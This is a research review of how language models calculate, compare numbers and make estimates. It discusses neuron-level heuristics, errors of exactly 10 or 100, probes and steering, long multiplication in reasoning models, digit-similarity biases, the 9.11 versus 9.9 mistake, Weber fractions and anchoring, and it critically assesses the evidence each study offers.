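Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models have no single method of calculation. They studied the four basic operations in Llama 3 8B and found similar results in Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. In their account, each important neuron applies a narrow rule, and the answer is the number with the most combined support from these rules.

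Their main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, the two rules together would leave 158, 168 and 178. Further rules could then decide between them, without any single neuron computing 158.

For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one type of rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%, and accuracy on other problems usually fell less. The drop was only partial because several rules support each answer.

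They also found that when the model failed, the relevant neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than when it succeeded. Having too few rules was not the cause, since the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average. The weaker support would explain why a model can solve one sum and fail on another that looks no harder.

### One method or many?

In all four accounts, a model works out several partial facts about the answer at the same time and then combines them, rather than adding one column at a time from the right and carrying, as children learn at school.

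Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Feucht and colleagues found a neuron that responds when the hour in a question is a multiple of 5. They count it as part of the circle that repeats every 5, but Nikankin and colleagues could equally call it a rule about multiples of 5.

Researchers disagree more substantially about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues consider them only part of the mechanism, and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the others. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, so their reusable mechanism does not contradict this finding. When they kept only their 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the new errors came in sums of two large numbers. They suspect that they missed neurons for larger circles, but the missing neurons could instead be ones that respond to broad ranges of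 answers.

The evidence that these models use circles to add is therefore strongest for the final digits of a sum. It is less clear how they get the sum's overall size right, and nobody has shown that the strongest models of late 2026 use any of these methods.

### Errors of exactly 10 or 100

Models' errors are further evidence that models work partly digit by digit. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern when adding 20 numbers.

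For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. A model that gets this wrong is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834.

An approximate sense of magnitude would produce a different pattern. For an adult with a Weber fraction of 0.12, the internal impression of 833 would vary with a standard deviation of about 100, so roughly two-thirds of estimates would lie between 733 and 933. Small errors would be more common than large ones, but 823, which is off by exactly 10, would be about as likely as 822 or 824. Since only one whole number in ten differs from 833 by a multiple of 10, at most about a tenth of the errors would be multiples of 10.

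People can make the same kind of error as models, though with a different system. Someone who forgets a carry when adding on paper is also wrong by exactly 10 or 100.

When GPT-J gave a wrong answer to a sum, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the problem arises when the model turns its representation of the sum into an answer. The scores it gives to possible answers rise and fall in a wave that repeats every ten numbers, so when 95 is correct, 85 and 105 also score highly. The scores also tend to decline as numbers get larger, which favors 85 over 105. Missed carries do not seem to explain the errors. If they did, the answers that were 10 too low should come mainly from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind.

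A wrong digit usually does more harm than a wrong letter. If a model writes "asprin" for "aspirin", readers can see the mistake and still understand the word, because few strings of letters are words. But almost every string of digits is a valid number, so if the model writes 875 mg for 375 mg, the wrong dose looks just as correct as the right one.

The size of the mistake also depends on which digit is wrong. Changing 375 to 376 increases the dose by 0.3%, but changing 375 to 875 increases it by 133%. A check that only measures edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, would treat these errors as equal because both have a distance of 1.

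### Right answers that the model does not state

A model may give a wrong answer even when it has calculated the correct result. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to read the correct result of a calculation from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B, and compared the probes' outputs with the model's answers.

| Operation | Model's answers that were correct | Wrong answers for which a probe found the correct result |
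|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | no errors |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% |

The last column uses a lenient test, counting a success if the probe for at least one layer was right. The subtraction figure is based on very few errors. The model's accuracy on division is so low that something other than calculation may have gone wrong, such as how it phrased or formatted its answers. GPT-J, an older model, got 98% of whole-number divisions by 5 right, although that is an easier task.

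Some layers seem to damage results that earlier layers got right. In more than 10% of all division problems, a probe could read the correct result before layer 5 but not after it. Štefánik and colleagues tried removing such layers one at a time. This reduced errors in four of six cases and, in the best case for multiplication, raised accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%.

They also tried to correct wrong answers by steering, an intervention that pushes a hidden state towards a chosen target. For each possible result $y$, they constructed a list of numbers $e_y$ that their probe would read as $y$, and mixed it into the hidden state $h$:

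$$h' = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\,e_y$$

With $\alpha=1$ the hidden state stays as it was, and with $\alpha=0$ the target replaces it completely. In tests on three models, steering corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors.

These are best-case figures, because Štefánik and colleagues report results for the value of $\alpha$ that worked best for each layer, operation and type of probe. They don't describe using a separate set of problems to choose $\alpha$, so the percentages would probably be lower on new problems with the settings fixed in advance.

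The method also needs the correct answer as its target, so it cannot replace a calculator. It is useful as evidence that the later layers use the wave-like code to produce an answer. The probes could have a more practical use in warning users when the result inside a model differs from its output, but they are not reliable enough yet. They failed to find the result in 26.1% of the multiplications that the model got right.

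### Long arithmetic in reasoning models

Reasoning models can avoid many of these problems by writing out each step, but they still make mistakes when numbers get long. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on arithmetic and other repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The models could reason at length but were not supposed to use code.

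In one task, the models multiplied 7,869 by numbers of different lengths, writing down the partial products first. The curves that Raju and Netrapalli fitted to the results give these accuracies:

| Length of the second number | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 digits | 85% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10 digits | 32% | 28% | 72% |
| 20 digits | 7% | 1% | 10% |

Addition was easier. On the curves, Flash's accuracy is 90% and R1's is 93% for two 10-digit numbers, falling to 50% and 45% for two 20-digit numbers. All three models date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 probably stay accurate on longer numbers.

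Raju and Netrapalli attribute the errors to imprecise attention to earlier tokens. To add one column, a model needs only two digits and a carry. If it also gives a little weight to the other digits, this adds noise, and longer numbers add more of it. A small amount does no harm, because the model must choose a definite digit at each step, which removes the noise much as rounding would. Once the noise passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong digit. The resulting formula is

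$$\text{accuracy}=P\left(\sum_{i=1}^{q}E_i^2<\tau^2\right)=\frac{\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

Here $c$ is the number of digits, and $q$ is roughly the number of different ways the model could plausibly go wrong. The errors $E_i$ follow a normal distribution whose spread grows in proportion to $c$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The constant $r$ measures the size of the noise relative to the threshold, and $\gamma$ and $\Gamma$ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. Accuracy stays close to 100% for short numbers, then falls quickly as they get longer. A simpler formula, in which every digit has the same independent chance of being wrong, did not fit the data well.

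The formula fitted most of the tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula fitted when they made the model follow a fixed procedure.

Their explanation is plausible, but the good fit is only indirect evidence for it. They did not measure attention inside the models, and a version of the formula with slower-growing noise fits about as well.

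The idea did lead to a useful prediction, that models should make fewer errors if each digit is labeled with its place. To test this, Raju and Netrapalli had Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 375 becomes $3x^2+7x+5$, and multiply those. For a 10-digit number, the fitted accuracy rose from 32% to 97%, above Pro's 72% with the ordinary prompt. Spelling out a procedure also helped with addition. When the models had to split two 20-digit numbers into lists of digits and add them column by column, accuracy rose from 50% to 79% for Flash and from 45% to 95% for R1.

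Outside such experiments, a model would normally use a tool, and Raju and Netrapalli note that models can easily write code for all of these tasks. But the model still has to copy the digits into the program and the result back into its answer, and it can make mistakes in either step. If it copies 3750 into a program as 375, for example, the program will calculate correctly but with the wrong number. The polynomial prompt included an instruction for Flash to check that it had not left out or repeated any digits when converting the numbers.

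## How models compare two numbers

A model asked whether 685 or 791 is closer to 785 only has to choose one of two numbers already in the prompt. Its choice depends on which measure of closeness it uses. 791 is closer in size, but 685 is closer in spelling because it differs from 785 by only one digit. Both measures can help a model predict its training text, because 785 may be a concentration in one sentence and a room number in the next.

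### The pull of the digits

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models how similar two numbers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and they rated pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance. One was the edit distance, which is 1 between 785 and 685. The other was a logarithmic distance, which depends only on the ratio of the two numbers:

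$$d_{\log}(x,y)=1-e^{-|\ln x-\ln y|}=1-\frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)}$$

On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The ratings therefore depend more on the numbers' size than on their spelling, but spelling explains about 12 percentage points of the variation that size does not.

Context changed the relative influence of edit distance and logarithmic distance but eliminated neither. The share explained by edit distance alone fell to 16% when the prompt marked the numbers as integers, as in int(785), and rose to 31% when it marked them as text, as in str(785). Edit distance also mattered more in unfamiliar notation. For Llama 3.1 70B, switching from base 10 to base 4 raised the share for edit distance from 11% to 37% and cut the share for logarithmic distance from 78% to 34%.

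A similarity rating cannot be wrong, and a person might also call 785 and 685 similar because both end in 85. So Marjieh and colleagues devised a question with a correct answer. The model needs a compound at about 785 parts per million (ppm) and has to choose between two test tubes, one with 685 ppm and one with 791 ppm. On the scales used for the ratings, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Edits needed to reach 785 | Similarity in spelling | Difference from 785 | Similarity in size |
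|---|---|---|---|---|
| 685 ppm | 1 | 0.67 | 100 ppm | 0.87 |
| 791 ppm | 2 | 0.33 | 6 ppm | 0.99 |

The wrong tube scores 0.33 higher than the right one, 791, on spelling similarity but only 0.12 lower on size similarity. A model that added the two similarities would need to give size almost three times as much weight as spelling to choose 791.

The models differed enormously in how often they chose the wrong tube:

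| Model | Wrong choices, three-digit numbers | Wrong choices, five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

The similarity ratings did not predict these choices. Edit distance explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings, three times as much as in Llama 3.1 70B's, yet GPT-4o almost never picked the wrong tube. The similarity of the digit strings seems to affect its answers when the question is vague, but not when the question is about an amount.

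Llama 3.1 8B's 47% error rate is hard to interpret, because a model that guessed would be wrong 50% of the time. In every test question, the option with digits more like the target's is further from it in value, so the questions can't distinguish a model misled by the digits from one that is confused. The tokenizer may also contribute to the errors. In one five-digit question, the target is 22565 and the options are 12565 and 28743. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits the target into 225|65 and the wrong option into 125|65, so they share the token 65, while the right option becomes 287|43 and shares no token with the target.

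### 9.11 and 9.9

Ni attributes the familiar mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to tokenization, saying that the model compares the final tokens, 11 and 9. This could explain the mistake in Llama 3, which has a token for 11, but models that read every digit separately, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, make it too. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen compares 9.11 with 9.8 step by step, finds that the whole-number parts are equal, and then reasons that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. It reads the digits correctly but treats the part after the decimal point as a whole number, as children often do when they first learn decimals.

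In software versions and document section numbers, 9.11 correctly comes after 9.9. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that a model may first use the context to work out what type of thing a string of digits is, then apply the operations that suit that type. If so, a model could rank 9.11 higher because it has mistaken a quantity for a label.

If this account is right, the wording around the numbers should matter, and it does. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B always ranked 9.11 above 9.8 in one prompt format and never did so in another. Tokenization alone therefore cannot determine the answer.

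Sandoval also claims to have found the mechanism, in which the even-numbered attention heads of layer 10 compare numbers and the odd-numbered heads do not. The evidence is weak. Sandoval ran the same question 1,000 times at a setting where the model always picks the most likely token, which is close to running it once. Sandoval tested only five pairs of decimals. The model got three right in both formats, and the repair fixed one of the other two. An appendix lists the question-and-answer prompt as the one that works, but the main text describes that format as the one that fails.

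Writing out the steps helps if the steps are right. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) includes an answer in which a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters compares 8.11 with 8.9 by first rewriting 8.9 as 8.90. Once both numbers have two decimal places, even the whole-number rule gives the right result, since 90 is more than 11. People who write prompts can also add zeros in this way.

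Examples like these show how the mistake arises but not how common it is. In a broader test, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), another version of Kreitner and colleagues' paper, found that almost all the models were perfect at finding the smallest or largest number in a list, sorting numbers, and placing a number in an interval. Comparing numbers in ordinary notation was largely a solved problem for strong models by late 2025.

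### Distances that do not follow size

Models can compare numbers correctly even if the distances between their internal representations of those numbers are distorted. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for distortions where numbers gain a digit. In psychology, categorical perception means that people notice differences more easily across a category boundary than within a category. For example, they more easily tell apart two similar speech sounds if the sounds belong to different consonants.

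Cacioli measured the distances between the hidden states of the numbers 4 to 20 in six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbors. Around 15, where the number of digits stays the same, the corresponding ratio was close to 1. The following formula also fitted the distances better than a purely logarithmic one in every layer of the main analysis, in all six models:

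$$d(x,y)=|\log x-\log y|+\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ lie on opposite sides of 10}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Cacioli set the added 1 in advance, and it exaggerates the jump. Taken literally, it would put 9 further from 10 than from 4. The measured steps are a better guide to the size of the distortion.

The improvement in fit was larger at 100 than at 10. This could partly be because the test around 100 used numbers from 70 to 130, which are closer together in ratio, so there was less variation for the purely logarithmic formula to fit. A similar test around 150 found almost no improvement.

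Llama 3 shows the jump even though it has single tokens for 9, 10, 99 and 100, so the jump does not require a change in the number of tokens. Cacioli found no jump between temperatures that people call cold and those they call hot, so a change of verbal category is not enough to cause one. The cause may be the number of written digits, or the different contexts in which one-digit and two-digit numbers appear. Dehaene and colleagues found in 1990 that people's response times also jump at some decade boundaries.

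The distortion hardly affected the answers. Four of the six models chose the larger number at least 99.9% of the time, and the other two just favored one answer position. For pairs with the same ratio, most models were slightly more confident when the numbers lay on opposite sides of the boundary. But this difference was clear only when the numbers were fairly far apart, so it does not show that models distinguish 9 from 10 more easily than 10 from 11.

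Distortions have more direct consequences in embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that search software can find texts with similar meanings. These models don't give answers, so users rely on the distances between the lists. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 of these models on phrases such as "5 meters". In two widely used models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two share ".5". The same happened with kilograms, liters and seconds.

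Opitz and Michail tested whether models order amounts correctly by their distance from a given amount. On average, the models ordered 68% of pairs correctly, against 50% by chance, and the best model reached 75%. Larger models were no better: Qwen3's embedding models scored 69% at both 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Training a linear probe to predict the true distances raised the average by only 1.5 points, which suggests that the models don't encode these distances in a simple form, though a different kind of probe might find more. If the same holds for milligrams as for kilograms, a search for notes about a 2.5 mg dose could rank notes about 7.5 mg above notes about 3 mg.

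### Knowing and stating which number is larger

Yuchi and colleagues trained probes on seven small models. When two numbers were in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, the probes picked the larger one much more accurately than the models did in their answers. The models were always right when both numbers were in the same notation, so the difficulty came from mixing notations.

The example is one of the hardest kind because its two numbers, 5.7 × 10² (570) and 580, differ by less than 2%. When the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, the small models did no better than guessing, even after five worked examples. GPT-4.1 got 75 to 85% of these pairs right.

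Yuchi and colleagues used one type of probe to read the size of each number separately, then compared the two readings. This method did no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. Another type of probe read which number was larger directly from the last token of the question, and in four of the seven models it did much better on close pairs. These four models had probably compared the numbers themselves, using more precise information than a rough magnitude.

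The probes scored higher than the models' own answers, but the comparison is unequal because Yuchi and colleagues trained the probes on 8,000 examples and gave the models only one worked example in the prompt. Llama-2-7B copied the position of the answer in that example, and Mistral 7B tended to do the same. This copying largely disappeared when the prompt contained several examples, with the correct answer alternating between first and second place. The models' low scores therefore reflect a failure to understand the task at least as much as a failure to use the sizes of the numbers.

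Fine-tuning provides a fairer comparison, because it gives the models the same 8,000 examples as the probes:

| Method | Average accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Model's answer after one worked example | 57.3% |
| Model's answer after fine-tuning | 91.6% |
| Model's answer after fine-tuning with an added probe loss | 94.8% |
| Probe | 96.4% |

Most of the 39-point gap disappears with ordinary fine-tuning. The added probe loss removes part of what is left. During this version of the training, a probe predicts from a late layer which number is larger, and the developer adds its loss to the usual one:

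$$L=L_{\text{text}}+0.02\,L_{\text{probe}}$$

The model then learns to give the right answer and to represent the comparison in a form the probe can read. This helped six of the seven models. The version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs improved most, from 84.1% to 95.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly, from 96.4% to 95.8%.

Yuchi and colleagues found that models gave better answers when trained to represent which of two numbers is larger, close to the point where they output the answer. Adding a loss for the size of each number instead did not help, perhaps because the models already represented the sizes well. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which is that better internal knowledge of numbers leads to better answers.

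### Weber fractions for language models

Cacioli's study of Weber's law tested whether models also behave as people do when they judge amounts. The main task gave each model 1,500 pairs of quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and asked which was larger, A or B. The larger quantity was between 1.05 and 3 times the smaller one. From the answers, Cacioli estimated Weber fractions:

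| Model | Correct answers | Weber fraction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | not given |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

The intervals for Llama and Qwen are too wide to establish that the models are as precise as humans, although both appear to fall within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli gives. At one end of its interval, Llama would be more precise than almost any person, and at the other, less precise than the average teenager in Halberda and colleagues' study.

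Llama's accuracy also depended less on the ratio between the quantities than a person's would. It was 75% when one quantity was 5% larger than the other, and rose to only 89% when one was three times the other, as with 28 and 84. In the standard model of the human number sense, someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would score about 57% on the close pairs and 99.9% on the distant ones. Llama's pattern would make sense if it usually worked out the exact numbers but sometimes misread a phrase or gave the wrong letter, regardless of the sizes. If so, a single Weber fraction is a poor summary of its behavior.

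Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio. On plain numerals it scored exactly 50%, because it kept choosing the same position. The prompt is a more likely cause of this than an inability to compare sizes, since Mistral was nearly perfect on numerals in Cacioli's intervention experiments and scored at least 99.9% in Cacioli's study of digit boundaries. These results cast doubt on Cacioli's conclusion that Mistral represents sizes but never learned to use them in comparisons. The prompt may also have affected the Weber fraction of 0.53.

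### Where in the model the comparison happens

Cacioli's interventions affected Llama's answers more at layer 5 than at layer 23, where the layout follows size most clearly. At layer 5, the effect also grew steadily with the strength of the push, while at layer 23 the strength made no difference. The average shift at layer 5 was 2.8 percentage points. For layer 23, the paper gives 0.1 percentage points in a table and 1.1 in the text, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

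Cacioli's study of digit boundaries found a similar contrast in Llama 3 8B for the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. Pushing along this direction changed the difference between the two answers' scores by 0.62 at layer 5, 0.02 at layer 16 and 0.06 at layer 23. But even the late pushes had at least ten times the effect of pushes in random directions, so Cacioli goes too far in calling the late layers causally inert.

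One possible explanation is that Llama has already compared the numbers and passed on the result by layer 23, so changing them there is too late. Levy and Geva changed digits at layer 3 partly for this reason. Yuchi and colleagues' results also point to the early layers, because models whose probes did well in the first three layers tended to state more correct answers, though this pattern is based on only seven models.

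### Comparing across units

When Cacioli asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to compare durations or distances, they scored no better than chance, between 47% and 50%. Their hidden states still had a logarithmic layout for both durations and distances. Cacioli considers this the study's most informative result because it appears to show that a model can lay out quantities by size without being able to compare them.

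However, the questions mixed units, such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours", so the models had to convert units before comparing. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with all durations in seconds and all distances in meters if the models represented equal amounts in different units as dissimilar. They did, but Cacioli never ran the single-unit test, reasoning that it would not change the study's overall verdict on Weber's law. The chance scores could therefore mean either that the models fail to compare durations or only that they fail to convert them.

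Newer models can compare across units, at least when the amounts are far apart. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on lengths and masses. A typical question was whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They described the difficulty of each question by a margin:

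$$\text{margin}=\log_{10} r_1-\log_{10} r_2+\log_{10} s_1-\log_{10} s_2$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units in meters (1 for a meter, 0.01 for a centimeter). For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04. It is negative because the second length is larger, and close to zero because the two are nearly equal. Accuracy was high when the margin was large in either direction and dropped sharply near zero. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than comparisons within one system.

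A model that converts units imprecisely would make such errors, but Sasaki and colleagues favor the explanation that models weigh two clues, which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit. In most questions, both clues give the same answer or one clearly dominates. They conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, since 110 is more than 1.2 but a meter is longer than a centimeter.

To test this, they predicted how strongly Qwen3 4B preferred one length over the other. Across all questions, the true margin explained 69% of the variation in its preferences, and the two clues, reduced to which side was larger, explained 82%. For pairs within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true margin explained 2% and the clues 76%. The margin hardly varies among such close pairs, which helps explain the 2%, but the preferences of a model that converted units accurately would not follow the clues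 so closely. Changing the parts of the hidden state linked to each clue also shifted the answers in the expected direction, which supports this explanation.

Choosing between 900 mg and 1 g poses the same problem, because 900 is the larger number but the gram is the larger unit, and the amounts differ by only about 10%. Sasaki and colleagues included masses in milligrams and grams and found the same general pattern. Their study also had pairs with the same unit, but it used different models from Cacioli's and did not test durations, so it doesn't replace the missing control.

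### The distance effect in models

People compare 1 and 9 faster than 8 and 9, a pattern called the distance effect, although they rarely get either pair wrong. A language model passes every token through the same number of layers, so if it answers immediately, it takes the same time for both pairs. Researchers therefore look for the effect in a model's errors, its confidence or the distances between its hidden states.

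Levy and Geva found no such effect of distance in Llama 3 8B's errors. They asked it to choose the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. It was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units (at most 9 apart), 3% that differed in the tens (10 to 90 apart) and 8% that differed in the hundreds (at least 100 apart). Someone who relied on an approximate sense of magnitude, with a Weber fraction of 0.12, would be right 51% of the time for 375 and 376, but 92% of the time for 375 and 475.

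Other studies do find a distance effect. Cacioli cites a 2023 report by Shah and colleagues that distance, size and ratio all affect how models represent numbers. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3's confidence in direct comparisons was too high to show an effect. When the prompt introduced the numbers indirectly, as the values of x and y, the model's confidence generally rose with the distance between them. GPT-3 showed a similar effect for the sizes of animals but not for the order of months or letters.

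In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters only on sequences from randomly generated programs, so it had never seen a sentence. Without changing its parameters, they then showed it examples in which the answer was the larger of two three-digit numbers. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, and 68% when the smaller was 14/15 of the larger. They liken this drop in accuracy to the distance effect that Moyer and Landauer found in people.

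A much simpler strategy gives almost the same figures. Suppose a model compares only the first digits and guesses when they are equal. If one three-digit number is half another, their first digits always differ, so the strategy is always right. If the ratio is 14/15, as with 560 and 600, the first digits are the same in about 65% of cases, assuming all larger numbers are equally likely. The strategy is then right 68% of the time. The model may not work this way, but a distance effect is still weak evidence for a sense of magnitude. Numbers close in size usually share their leading digits, which makes them harder to compare for any system that reads the later digits less reliably.

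Levy and Geva's pairs avoid this problem because two of the three digits are always the same. Their result suggests that Llama 3 8B can use all three digits about equally well. When both numbers are in ordinary notation, it can compare them digit by digit, and the distance between them has little effect on its accuracy. Digits do not line up for "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", 5.7 × 10² and 580, or 110 cm and 1.2 m, so a model has to convert at least one side or rely on rough clues, and its accuracy falls as the amounts get closer. This explanation would reconcile most of the findings, but they come from different models and prompts. A direct test would give the same model the same pairs in matching and in mixed notation.

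People also combine the two methods, as their slower comparison of 47 and 62 indicates. In people, though, the sense of magnitude affects response times even for single digits, which don't need converting.

The number of tokens a reasoning model writes is a closer equivalent to response time, because it can increase when a problem is harder. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared the number of tokens that OpenAI's open models wrote with people's response times on arithmetic problems. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the problems were written in numerals but not in words, and the 120-billion-parameter model reproduced this difference better than the 20-billion-parameter one. Apparently no published study has tested whether a reasoning model writes more tokens to compare 8 and 9 than to compare 1 and 9. Marjieh and colleagues did not test reasoning models either, so it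 is also unknown whether writing out steps removes the influence of the digits.

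## How models produce estimates: anchors and round numbers

A model that compares 8 with 9 has both numbers in its prompt. If someone asks how many people in a town have diabetes, the model has to produce a new number, and it writes that number one token at a time. For a model that writes single digits, the probability of answering 375 is

$$P(375)=P(3)\times P(7\mid 3)\times P(5\mid 37)\times P(\text{stop}\mid 375)$$

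The last factor is needed because 3750 starts with the same three digits.

A model may not write the number to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose it gives 200 a probability of 40%, and 150, 170 and 180 a probability of 20% each. If the software always picks the most likely token, a model with three-digit tokens writes 200. A model with single-digit tokens writes 1 first, because 60% of the probability is on numbers that start with 1, so it can no longer write 200.

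These probabilities also depend on which numerals usually appear in similar text, so an estimate can reflect how common a numeral is in such text as well as information about the quantity.

### Favorite numerals

Asking a model for a random number is a good way to study such habits, because there is no quantity to estimate. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability of every answer from 1 to 30 in 15 open models, before and after instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. Tuning made the probabilities less even in all 15. In Gemma 3 4B, the probability of 17 rose from about 3%, the same as in an even spread, to 99.96%. Other models had different favorites, such as 14 for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Qwen3 1.7B. People have favorites too. Kubovy and Psotka found that 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9.

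Changing a single neuron can change which number a model picks most often. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3 4B for a number between 1 and 40. When they set one neuron to zero, the share of answers that were 17 rose from 2% to 77%. In another experiment, they increased the same neuron's activity just before the model answered, and the answer changed from 17 to 15. Both answers begin with 1, and the change to the neuron ended before the model processed that 1, so the model's stored hidden states must have carried the effect over to the second digit. Huang and Liu say they have not found where the model's natural preferences come from or the full mechanism behind them.

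Habits also affect digits when there is a correct answer. In many collections of real-world numbers, the first digit follows Benford's law:

$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

In many real-world datasets, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew toward small digits in a large collection of training text. They then gave six open models calculations whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits, and in Mistral 7B the bias was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer.

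Shao and colleagues traced the bias to neurons in the late layers that favor particular digits. When they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored the digit 1, Mistral's share of 1s on one task fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. This is good evidence that these neurons affect which digits the model writes. Shao and colleagues also conclude that the neurons cause wrong answers, but the evidence for this is weaker because switching them off created about as many errors as it fixed. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points.

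### Anchoring in people and models

Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to shift toward a number seen beforehand. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel of fortune that landed on 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked people to estimate it. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

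*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used the same design on six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. It asked about other groups of countries because the models might have read about the original experiment. For each question, it computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and averaged the answers, weighted by their probabilities. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised this average by a median of 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in the human experiment. This does not show that models are less susceptible to anchoring, because the human figure comes from people's answers to one question and the model figure comes from weighted averages on five questions.

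Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models with two kinds of anchor. For 60 questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. For another 40, they put an irrelevant statement before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." They asked each question 100 times per condition for most models. For the first kind of anchor, they measured the strength of the effect with the anchor index:

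$$A=\left|\frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor}-\text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor}-\text{low anchor}}\right|$$

An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means the estimates move as far as the anchors do. Huang and colleagues counted a question as showing anchoring if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For irrelevant numbers, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20%.

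| Model | Anchoring after "higher or lower" | Anchoring after an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 50.0% of questions | 61.1% of questions |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Tversky and Kahneman's result gives an index of 20/55, or 0.36, which would not count as anchoring. Both measures ignore the direction of the change, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchor could count as anchored. Huang and colleagues found an average index of 0.34 for GPT-4o, 0.32 for Qwen3 and 0.28 for DeepSeek R1, while the index for people is usually 0.4 to 0.6. For these stronger models, the results do not support the paper's claim that most models are at least as susceptible as people.

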